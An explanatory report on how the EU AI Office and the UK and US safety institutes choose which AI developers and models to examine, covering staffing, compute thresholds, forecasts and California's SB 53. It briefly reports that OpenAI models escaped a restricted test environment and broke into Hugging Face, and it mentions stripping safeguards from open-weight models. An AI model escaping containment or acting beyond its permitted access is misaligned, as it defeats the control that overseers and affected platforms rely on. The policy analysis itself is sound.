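# How oversight bodies choose which AI developers and models to scrutinise

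## Why oversight bodies cannot examine every developer

Since 2023 several governments have set up public bodies to examine advanced AI models and the companies that train them, known as developers. The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, is a regulator that enforces the AI Act and has legal powers over developers. The UK's AI Security Institute and a small testing centre inside the US Commerce Department are safety institutes, which work by agreement and test what companies let them test. In this report, "oversight body" means either kind, and "scrutiny" means anything such a body does to examine a developer, from a single written question to months of testing.

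None of the three has enough staff to scrutinise every developer closely, let alone every model. Each therefore decides which developers to examine first and how deeply, knowing that it won't get to them all.

### Capacity and workload

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, like those behind ChatGPT. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the staff of its evaluation unit at 36. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) gives a Commission official's figures of 38 people in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance, out of 145 in the whole Office. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, had earlier told a member of the European Parliament that the safety unit employed over 40, according to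 *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). Whichever count is right, about 70 people enforce the rules, and about half of them do the technical work on the most advanced models.

More staff are coming, though reports disagree about when. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, described 38 additional people as part of an expansion already under way. Soares reports the same number as a proposal that depends on the EU's 2027 budget, and Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* mentions about 40 posts opening during 2027. The slower timeline is more believable because it accounts for the budget procedure that the posts still have to go through. The expansion would bring the two units to about 110 people. The think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the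 EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 by 2030 for the supervision of general-purpose models alone. Testing models is also only one of the Office's responsibilities, which Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put at well over 100.

The American centre is much smaller. It gets $10 million a year and has no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The amount may be less, since the congressional statement quoted by Federal Budget IQ gives it as "up to" $10 million. The centre was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In June 2026, a House committee advanced a bill that would write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House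 Science* (2026).

The UK spends about eight times as much. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) planned £66 million for the AI Security Institute in 2025/26, then £60 million a year until 2029/30. £60 million is about $80 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The gap will probably widen, because in October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives no period for the money, but spreading it over four years would raise the ratio to about twelve to one.

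With that budget, the institute employs over 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to DSIT's annual report for 2025 to 2026. It opened in November 2023, so the better-funded of the two institutes has tested roughly one model a month.

The number of models that might deserve scrutiny is harder to determine than the number of people available to examine them, because it depends on what one counts. People constantly modify open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The workload is enormous if every modified copy counts, but fairly small if only models that match or beat the best existing ones do. In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute (2024), as the UK body then called itself, stated that it lacked the capacity to evaluate all released models. It had two dozen researchers then and has grown about fourfold since,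 but the thirty-odd models it has examined in more than two years are still only a selection of those released.

Oversight bodies cannot examine every developer partly because a serious examination takes a lot of skilled labour. The institute's 2024 account lists four methods. Automated question sets take the least labour, but give only a broad, shallow picture of a model's abilities. In red-teaming, specialists probe the model's abilities and try to break its safeguards. "Uplift" studies compare what people can do with the model against what they can do with existing tools such as web search. Agent evaluations test what the model does when it can make plans and use software by itself. For one early study of cyber-attacks, security experts from the firm Trail of Bits had to divide an attack into separate tasks, then score language models on each against the performance of experts. The institute's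 agenda also included chemical and biological misuse, effects on society, autonomous behaviour and the strength of safeguards, and most of these questions arise again with each new model.

### Three decisions

People debating triage often conflate three decisions that are better kept separate: which developers the rules cover, which ones to examine first, and how deeply to examine them.

Legislators write into law which developers the rules cover. Under the AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model (whoever places it on the EU market, usually the developer) must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. Providers of models that the Act classes as having systemic risk, a smaller group, must also assess and reduce large-scale dangers such as cyber-attacks. These duties apply whether or not anyone checks, so a company can be covered for years without an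 official ever examining it.

Oversight bodies must judge what to examine first, and they can rank by issue or by company. Just before enforcement began, *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026) reported that the AI Office was expected to start with priority issues common to all providers, such as safety and security. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for active enforcement, told Soares that an office with so few enforcement staff should concentrate on the handful of providers with the most capable models. The two approaches are compatible, but the first would begin with the same question to every provider and the second with many questions to a few.

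Oversight bodies leave in-depth examination until last. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* presents "technical compliance dialogues", in effect structured conversations with a provider's staff, as the preferred first tool. If those aren't enough, the AI Office can demand information or access to a model for testing, require the provider to reduce a risk, fine it up to 3% of global annual turnover, or have the model taken off the market. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The UK institute's method starts with broad automated tests, which show specialists what needs a closer look.

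In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a restricted testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI would be near the top of almost any priority list. But the AI Act generally exempts testing done before a model's release, which left enforcement unclear, according to a New York Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Better prioritising wouldn't have solved this problem, because it came from the law's scope. Yet if the law is widened to cover more companies and the staff stays the same, each company gets less attention.

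### The usual criteria

Oversight bodies and legislators mostly draw on five criteria, and the same one can serve for scope, order or depth.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties or closer scrutiny begin. Compute thresholds are convenient because developers can estimate a model's training compute before there is a model to test. Company size, usually measured in revenue, is also easy to establish in advance, but it is a better indicator of which developers can afford the paperwork than of which models are dangerous.

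Deployment scale is how widely people use a model or product, normally measured in users. It indicates roughly how many people a fault would reach, but only after release. A capability indicator is a test result or estimate of what a model can do. It comes closest to what oversight bodies worry about, but someone has to run the tests, which uses some of the capacity that triage is supposed to save. Track record is a developer's history of incidents, compliance and cooperation, and a new company has none.

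The first four are measurements of some kind, while track record needs more interpretation, since a developer that reports many incidents may be careless or just honest. All five are stand-ins for risk. The AI Safety Institute acknowledged this in 2024, when it named training compute and expected accessibility (how easily people could get hold of a model) as inputs to its choices, called them proxies, and said it meant to develop more rigorous estimates.

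### Missed and wasted cases

Any criterion used as a stand-in for risk will miss some risky developers or models (missed cases) and select some low-risk ones, which use up the oversight body's capacity (wasted cases).

Suppose that developers release 40 models in a year and an oversight body can carry out 8 deep evaluations. Five of the models need one, but nobody knows which five. The body uses a filter, such as a compute threshold, to select 15 models, and four of the risky five are among them. The filter misses the fifth, which is dangerous but small and cheap to train. The other 11 models selected are low-risk, so any evaluation of them is wasted.

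There are also only 8 places for 15 models. If the body has no other information and draws lots, it will evaluate on average 8/15 of the four risky models, or about 2.1. The table shows how the results change as the filter gets looser or tighter. All its figures are invented, on the assumption that the filter is reasonably good.

| Models that pass the filter | Risky models among them | Risky models missed by the filter | Low-risk models that pass | Risky models reached by 8 evaluations, on average |
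|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (no filter) | 5 | 0 | 35 | 1.0 |
| 25 | 5 | 0 | 20 | 1.6 |
| 15 | 4 | 1 | 11 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.0 |

Loosening the filter from 15 models to 25 brings in the small dangerous model, but also nine more low-risk ones. Tightening it to 8 removes six low-risk models and loses one more risky one. The loosest filter misses the fewest risky models, but the best result in the last column comes from the filter that passes exactly as many models as the body can evaluate, even though it misses two of the five risky ones. Tightening the filter further only does harm, because about half the evaluation places go unused.

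This result assumes that the body draws lots among the models that pass the filter, and it can do better if it has a quick way to sort them. Suppose it runs a short test on all 25 models from the looser filter, and ten short tests take as much staff time as one deep evaluation. The short tests then take as much time as two and a half deep evaluations, which leaves enough for five. If the tests ranked the models perfectly, all five evaluations would go to the right models. The ranking won't be perfect, but the body will still beat every row of the table if at least four of the five go to the right models. The body could instead give all 15 models about half an evaluation each, but this makes sense only if half an evaluation is enough to notice the danger.

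In practice nobody can fill in such a table, because the number of risky models is unknown. A wasted case shows up straight away in staff time, and probably in complaints from the developer, while a missed case may not show up until something goes wrong, and perhaps not even then. An oversight body that adjusts its filter in response to complaints will therefore tend to screen out too many cases.

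### Legal powers and consent

The example assumes that the body can examine any model it picks, which is roughly true for a regulator. According to Pisonero Hernández, Virkkunen told parliament that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory from August 2026. The UK institute, however, describes itself as "not a regulator" and as a supplementary layer of oversight, and it relies on access agreements with the major developers. The American centre also depends on voluntary cooperation.

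When an oversight body needs developers' consent to test their models, refusals limit how many risky models it can examine. If two of the five risky models in the example belong to developers who refuse, the body can examine at most three, however well it sets its filter. The missed models may not be a random sample, since a developer with something to hide has more reason to refuse. An institute that tests whoever cooperates could therefore learn most about the most careful companies. Open-weight models are a partial exception, because anyone can download them. The AI Security Institute has measured the cyber capabilities of two, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. But the public can download a model only after its release, so pre-deployment testing (testing by an outside body before a model comes out) still requires the developer's help.

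A regulator has other constraints. It can act only within the scope of its law, whereas an institute can test anything a developer will hand over, including an unreleased model. A regulator's criteria are often public, so developers can plan around them, while the UK institute keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. Choosing which company to scrutinise also has political consequences. Soares recounts that when the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies.

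Safety institutes and regulators also examine developers for different reasons. A safety institute wants to learn what new models can do, so its best target is the model it would learn most from, even if the developer has done nothing wrong. A regulator wants compliance, including from companies it never examines. Touzet expected the first three to six months of EU enforcement to "set the tone for years". If she is right, an early investigation can be worthwhile for its effect on other developers, even if the model investigated turns out to be harmless.

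## The EU AI Act's training-compute threshold

The AI Act uses training compute to decide which providers of general-purpose models have heavier duties. If a developer uses more than 10^25 FLOP to train a model, the law presumes that the model has systemic risk. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyber-attacks. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimates that the computing for a training run of that size costs about $7 million, assuming cheap chip rental.

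The presumption can be wrong in both directions, and the Act allows for that. Providers can argue that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP doesn't belong in the category, and the Commission can add models trained with less.

### How a model enters the category

Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Applying that definition directly would mean testing every model against the best ones, so legislators added the compute threshold as a shortcut. They explained in the Act's preamble (European Commission, *Recital 111*) that compute was one of the relevant approximations for capability at the time, and that 10^25 was an initial figure, to be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improved.

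According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will cross it. Providers usually learn this before they cross, because they reserve computing capacity long before they use it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore ask providers to estimate the model's total training compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25 floating-point operations, the two-week period starts then. If it is below, the provider must keep track of its compute for as long as it develops the model.

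The notice has to give the compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider estimated it. The Commission accepts a 30% margin of error, so a provider could in good faith report 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that actually took 1.1 × 10^25.

Along with the notice, a provider can submit arguments that its model, exceptionally, doesn't pose systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the guidelines limit what it can argue. It can use benchmark results or forecasts to show that the model isn't among the most advanced, but it can't rely on its safeguards. In the Commission's view, a model with safeguards still has the risks they are meant to reduce. The Commission also considers how far above the threshold the model is. The provider's duties continue unless and until the Commission accepts the arguments. Even then, the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially.

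For models below the threshold, the Commission can use its power of designation, which means putting a model into the category by individual decision. It has to consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in full in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*:

- the number of parameters (the adjustable numerical values inside the model)
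- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or a substitute such as the cost, duration or energy use of training
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmarks and evaluations of capability, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- reach among businesses in the EU
- the number of registered end-users

The annex has no weights or minimum scores, so the Commission has a lot of discretion. A designated provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

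A provider has the heavier duties as soon as its model's training compute crosses 10^25 FLOP, even if it has not notified the Commission. If it fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model anyway and fine the provider. But when the Commission designates a model under the Annex XIII criteria, the duties begin only when the Commission informs the provider. A capable model trained with little compute can therefore be on sale for months without its provider having these duties.

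The AI Office can learn of such models from a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts recruited by the European Commission. According to the Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must include the facts, the panel's reasons and a contact at the provider. Under the rule in Springflod's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, a simple majority of the panel's members must approve it, which means 31 votes on a full panel. The Office may then use its investigative powers, but it doesn't have to.

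Sixty outside experts are a considerable help to an office with fewer than 40 people in its safety unit. The need for a majority probably prevents frivolous alerts, but it also means an expert who notices something worrying must persuade 30 colleagues before an alert can go out.

### What the Commission counts

Before asking whether a model has systemic risk, a developer needs to know whether it is a general-purpose model. The July 2025 guidelines set a lower compute threshold for this. They aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Under the guidelines, a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with one billion parameters on a lot of data.

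The 10^23 FLOP figure is only an indicator. A model that does only one task, such as transcribing speech, playing chess or predicting the weather, isn't general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP. A model below 10^23 FLOP can count as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile.

The guidelines also cover companies that modify someone else's model, for instance by training it further on their own data. Such a company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The Commission chose a proportion instead of a fixed amount because training a larger model on the same extra data takes more compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, it must use a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 if it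 doesn't.

Oddly, this means that a company modifying one of the largest models can use less compute before it becomes a provider if it doesn't know how much the original took. For example, if the original took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a company that knows this can use almost 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, but one that doesn't can use only a quarter of that.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently use a third of the original model's training compute, the level at which the modifier becomes a provider. This mostly helps triage, because it keeps many thousands of adapted open-weight models out of the AI Office's workload. But a modification that uses little compute can still be dangerous. Stripping the safeguards from an open-weight model takes a tiny fraction of its training compute, so whoever does it will almost never become a provider.

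### Two worked examples

For many language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training requires for each token. Running the text through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how the parameters should change takes about four more.

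Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the threshold.

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, needs more care. It has 671 billion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts", a design in which each token passes through only part of the network. About 37 billion parameters are active for any one token. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens:

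6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the threshold. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25, well above it. The guidelines define P as the total number of parameters, but they give the formula only for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Their more general method multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass, so it excludes inactive parameters.

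Another method in the guidelines provides a check by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed the developer achieved. DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million chip-hours. If each chip could perform 989 trillion operations per second and ran at half that speed on average, as the Commission assumes in one of its examples, the total is about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. This estimate is rougher because it depends on the assumed utilisation, but it is also below the threshold.

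In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks and came close to the best closed models of the time. DeepSeek used less than a tenth of the compute that Meta had used five months earlier. To reach 10^25 FLOP with the same design, it would have had to train V3 on about 45 trillion tokens, three times as many as it used.

V3 shows that a model can be near the top in capability and still be far below the threshold. This doesn't mean V3 was dangerous. If the rules had applied at the time, V3 might well have met the definition of high-impact capabilities, but DeepSeek wouldn't have had to notify anyone. According to the guidelines, unless the Commission adopts further criteria, only meeting the compute threshold or modifying a model already in the category triggers the duty to notify, so the Commission would have had to find V3 itself and designate it.

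The threshold can also select less obvious candidates. The research group Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP includes Metabrain AI, from the Saudi oil company Aramco, at an estimated 1.1 × 10^25. On compute alone, Metabrain AI ranks above DeepSeek-V3, and I doubt many people planning a programme of safety tests would choose that order.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a very crude measure of risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to mean greater capabilities, and greater capabilities tend to mean greater risk. Each of these links is imperfect, so the link between compute and risk is weaker than any of them. But they argue that an oversight body has to sort models before it has test results for them, and that compute is the best information available at that point.

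The main advantage of a compute threshold is that developers can estimate compute in advance, so an oversight body can prepare and can ask for security measures while training is still under way. Compute is also easy to measure, with a short calculation from figures the developer already has.

Outsiders can, at least in principle, check how much computing a developer used to train a model. A cloud company knows how much computing a customer has used and can confirm it without seeing the model's design or training data. This is less reassuring when a developer owns its data centres. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, covers the difficulty of verifying both declared and undeclared training runs.

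The last advantage is that a high threshold leaves out universities, small companies and individual researchers, because large training runs are expensive. But computing is getting cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the number of operations a dollar buys doubles about every two years, so the $7 million run of 2024 would cost about half as much in 2026.

Sara Hooker, who led Cohere's research lab, Cohere For AI, argues against compute thresholds because compute doesn't predict capability or risk well enough. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarises her paper for policymakers. Cohere develops models itself, so it has an interest in the rules. The policy writer Dean Ball makes a more economic case against thresholds in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional.

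#### Efficiency gains

Better data, training methods and model designs let developers do more with less compute. Cohere gives the example of Falcon 180B, which much smaller models such as Llama-3 8B outperform. The comparison is slightly misleading, because the numbers in those names are parameter counts, and small models often train on far more data. Falcon has over 22 times as many parameters as the Llama model, but it trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama on 15 trillion, so by the formula above Falcon took only about five times the compute. The example still supports the point, because Falcon used much more compute and performs worse.

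The speed of these gains matters more than any single example. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article that broadly favours thresholds, cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. If that rate has held since the EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, a developer in December 2026 needs about a tenth as much compute for the same result, so a result that took 10^25 FLOP then now takes about 10^24.

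Defenders of compute thresholds usually reply that new dangers will still appear first in the largest models, because the developers with the most compute benefit from better methods too. Transformer's essay *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* makes this argument for "anticipated risks", which come from capabilities that models don't have yet but may soon. A threshold just above the current best models would ensure that somebody tests the next generation before release.

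I find this convincing for capabilities that no model has yet. It helps much less once a dangerous capability exists and starts to spread to models trained with less compute. Hacking by an AI acting alone stopped being just an anticipated risk in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. An oversight body now needs to know how soon a model trained with a tenth of the compute will be able to do the same, and it can't learn that from a filter for the largest models. The Transformer essay leaves open whether thresholds should eventually fall for this reason.

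#### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "parent", so that the student acquires some of the parent's abilities with much less compute. Under the Commission's guidelines, the student's total includes the compute used to generate its training data, unless that data is public, but not the compute that went into the parent.

A student model can fall well below the threshold even when its parent is far above it, because the student's total excludes the compute used to train the parent. For example, a parent with 400 billion active parameters might take 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, five times the threshold. If it then writes a trillion tokens of private training data for the student, at about two operations per parameter per token, that adds 8 × 10^23 FLOP to the student's total. The student's own training takes another 4 × 10^24 FLOP,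 which brings its official total to 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the threshold.

The parent model may be in scope separately if the developer sells it or needs it for internal processes essential to its products. But most people would use the student model, and if its weights are open, the developer can't recall it.

Ball raised a similar worry about model merging, in which developers combine existing models into a better one with hardly any new training. The Commission's guidelines close this gap by adding the compute of the merged models to the total. The Commission could have treated distillation the same way, but it would be difficult to trace which models a student model learned from, especially when it was trained on text from another company's model that had already spread across the internet.

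#### Reinforcement learning and compute at the time of use

Early scaling research focused on pre-training, the first phase of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Developers now rely more on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and is trained to favour the approaches that worked. They also let models "think" for longer before answering, which uses more compute for each question. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, made both methods prominent.

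Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute. They reported that later training usually took about 1% as much compute and that remeasuring every adapted version would be a burden. They also noted that improvements after pre-training could be equivalent to a five- to twentyfold increase in compute, and suggested that regulators could set the threshold lower as a safety margin.

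The Commission uses a broader count, which includes all compute that directly changes the model's parameters, and therefore reinforcement learning. It also counts the compute used to generate private training data, including data the developer discards. On a natural reading, this covers the model's practice attempts during reinforcement learning. The Commission exempts the compute used to train separate "reward models", which score those attempts. As reinforcement learning has grown, the broader count has come to look like the better choice.

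Neither method covers compute at the time of use. The Act counts compute only up to deployment, so two models with the same training compute have the same total even if one becomes far more capable when a customer pays for an hour of thinking. Transformer's essay suggests that lawmakers could count this compute as well, or extend the rules to any model that performs as well as those above the threshold. Counting it would mean the total could no longer be known before release, which is the measure's main advantage, because nobody knows in advance how much compute users will use. The performance test is more promising, but it requires evaluations, and the Act already has a version of it because the Commission can designate models.

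#### Gaming

Cohere warns that a threshold could encourage developers to work around the number instead of reducing risk. Ball thinks this incentive would be unusually strong because companies already want to cut compute costs, and a threshold would give them another reason to do so. Banks, by contrast, generally want to grow even though American law applies stricter rules to larger ones.

Heim and Koessler answer that, with a given design and training method, a developer who cuts compute gets a weaker and therefore less risky model. A benchmark score is easier to manipulate without much loss of capability. If a developer finds a more efficient method, Heim and Koessler regard this as ordinary progress, not evasion. That is a fair description of motives, but an oversight body will miss the model whatever the motive. Distillation is also an exception to their argument, because it lets a developer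 keep much of the capability while most of the compute is left out of the official total.

Developers seem less likely to conceal the size of a training run outright. Some people fear they will do this by spreading training across many sites, but Transformer's essay argues that a company about to spend hundreds of millions on a model has too much to lose by lying to the government about it.

I think the strongest argument for using compute is that the alternatives work poorly as a first step. Judging every model by its capabilities would require expensive tests on thousands of models, nearly all of them harmless. The burden would fall hardest on small developers, whom critics of thresholds often want to protect. Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute only to decide which models deserve a closer look, and to base the required safeguards mainly on test results. The AI Act partly follows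 this plan. A provider whose model is above the threshold has to evaluate it and reduce the risks it finds, but the model leaves the systemic-risk category only if the Commission agrees.

Ball's last objection is about how the threshold's coverage will change over time. If regulators keep raising it to match the best models, it will cover only the largest companies, which in his view already test their models seriously. If they leave it alone, it will eventually cover much of the industry. The first point is disputable, since an oversight body may want to check those companies' tests itself. The second is a prediction, and other researchers have tried to estimate how widely a fixed threshold would apply.

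### How many models will cross the threshold

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will pass various compute thresholds by the end of 2028. They started from Epoch AI's database of notable models and projected the total compute available for AI, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year. For 2025 and 2026, they assigned 40% of it to training released models, and for later years 30%. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, and ran the calculation 1,000 times with varying assumptions.

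The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets. The middle columns are running totals, and the last column counts only each year's new models. A US export rule of January 2025 set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, and California's and New York's laws use the same threshold.

| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP | New models within a factor of ten of the largest run |
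|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The number above 10^25 rises by more each year, from about 32 new models in 2026 to 48 in 2028.

Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020–2023, and the true numbers always fell within their 90% intervals. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they had fitted the model to data that included those years. Their estimate of 23 models for the end of 2024, compared with 24 in Epoch AI's data, is a somewhat better test, although they used the known size of that year's largest model.

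Later counts suggest the forecast is about right, or a little low. Epoch AI had found 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by mid-April 2025, six of them from the previous two months. At that pace the total would have reached about 55 by the end of the year, above the forecast's median of 45 but inside its interval. For 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI projects around 30 notable models by the start of 2027, compared with Kumar and Manning's 24, and over 200 by the start of 2030. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months, which also fits the forecast.

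The AI Office's actual caseload could be smaller than these totals, because some of the models are never on sale in the EU and providers may persuade the Commission to exempt others. It could also be larger, because the database excludes models that aren't notable and the forecast excludes companies that become providers by modifying a model.

The counts also depend on estimates, since many developers don't publish their training compute. Epoch AI's figure for Claude 3 Opus, 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, is a low-precision estimate based on the model's benchmark scores. This method is reasonable for a public database, but it infers compute from capability, whereas the threshold uses compute to predict capability. The AI Office can instead require the provider to supply the actual figure.

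### A threshold that moves

Kumar and Manning suggest instead tying the threshold to the largest training run so far. A regulator could announce, say every three months, that the rules cover any new model trained with at least a tenth of the record amount of compute. If the record were 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25, and it would rise with the next record.

The appeal for a small office is a steady workload. The median forecast stays at 14 to 16 new models a year (last column of the table), while a fixed threshold covers more new models each year. A regulator could also adjust the factor to match its staff. The median is 6 to 8 models a year within about a factor of three of the record, and 20 to 24 within about a factor of thirty.

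A moving threshold would also suit the Act's definition better than the current fixed number. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those of the most advanced models, and the European Commission confirms in the guidelines that it doesn't understand this as a fixed level. In its answers to common questions, the Commission likewise describes systemic risks as coming from the most advanced models "at any given point in time", or from others with an equivalent impact. Heim and Koessler conclude that the compute figure would have to move with the best models.

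Providers can follow the EU's code of practice to show compliance. The experts who drafted its safety chapter said in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had assumed only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, and warned that the 10^25 threshold might soon become unsuitable. One provider can have several models, so their provider count isn't directly comparable with the forecasts. But duties designed for around ten large companies may be excessive for the fortieth company to cross the threshold.

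Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It does this through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that doesn't reopen the whole law, and it can add benchmarks and other indicators in the same way. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but that the Commission hadn't committed to one. The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives the Act's text as of 27 July 2026, after the package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, and the threshold is still 10^25.

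Unlike a fixed threshold, one that moves with the largest training run could leave a developer unsure before training whether the rules will apply, because the answer would depend on what competitors do. The regulator would also need to know the size of the largest run, which its developer may want to keep secret. Kumar and Manning add that the risk may depend on the absolute amount of compute rather than on how close it is to the record. For example, a model that can help with a serious cyber-attack would still be dangerous after another developer trained a bigger one.

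If the Commission leaves the threshold unchanged, providers whose models are no longer among the most advanced can still ask it to release them from the obligations the threshold triggers. This would remove models that don't need scrutiny one by one, but the AI Office would have to use its scarce specialists to confirm that each model is unremarkable. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of these reviews.

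Raising the threshold to 5 × 10^25 FLOP would not help cover the models it now misses. It would exclude Llama 3.1 405B and leave DeepSeek-V3 even further below the threshold. Including V3 would require lowering the threshold to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which would bring in many more models than the AI Office could examine. The practical way to cover a capable model trained with little compute is designation, which depends on the AI Office or the Scientific Panel noticing the model in time.

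## California and New York's tests of compute and revenue

California and New York also use a training compute threshold, but theirs is 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's, and they add a test of the developer's revenue. A developer that meets only the compute test has a few basic duties. One that also earns more than $500 million a year must publish its plans for managing the most serious risks and show how it applies them.

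### California's SB 53

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety plans for the largest models and let the state sue for damages after a disaster. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts to draft a policy (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). The next bill, SB 53, is mostly about transparency. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

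California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning after the original run. Anyone who has trained or started to train such a model is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that have the same owner.

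| Duty under SB 53 | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model on release, such as its intended uses and restrictions | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year | No | Yes |
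| Publish summaries of risk assessments with each new model, and say how far outside evaluators took part | No | Yes |
| Send the state a summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months | No | Yes |

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons such as biological ones, committing a cyber-attack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A large developer must explain in its framework how it decides that a model is capable enough to pose such a risk. Legislators chose the compute and revenue figures but left the capability indicators to the companies.

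Developers have 15 days to report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. If someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents. The office must review developers' reports and may review those from the public, but SB 53 gives it no power to test models. It could use the reports to decide which companies to question, although it would have to rely on other authorities to investigate them.

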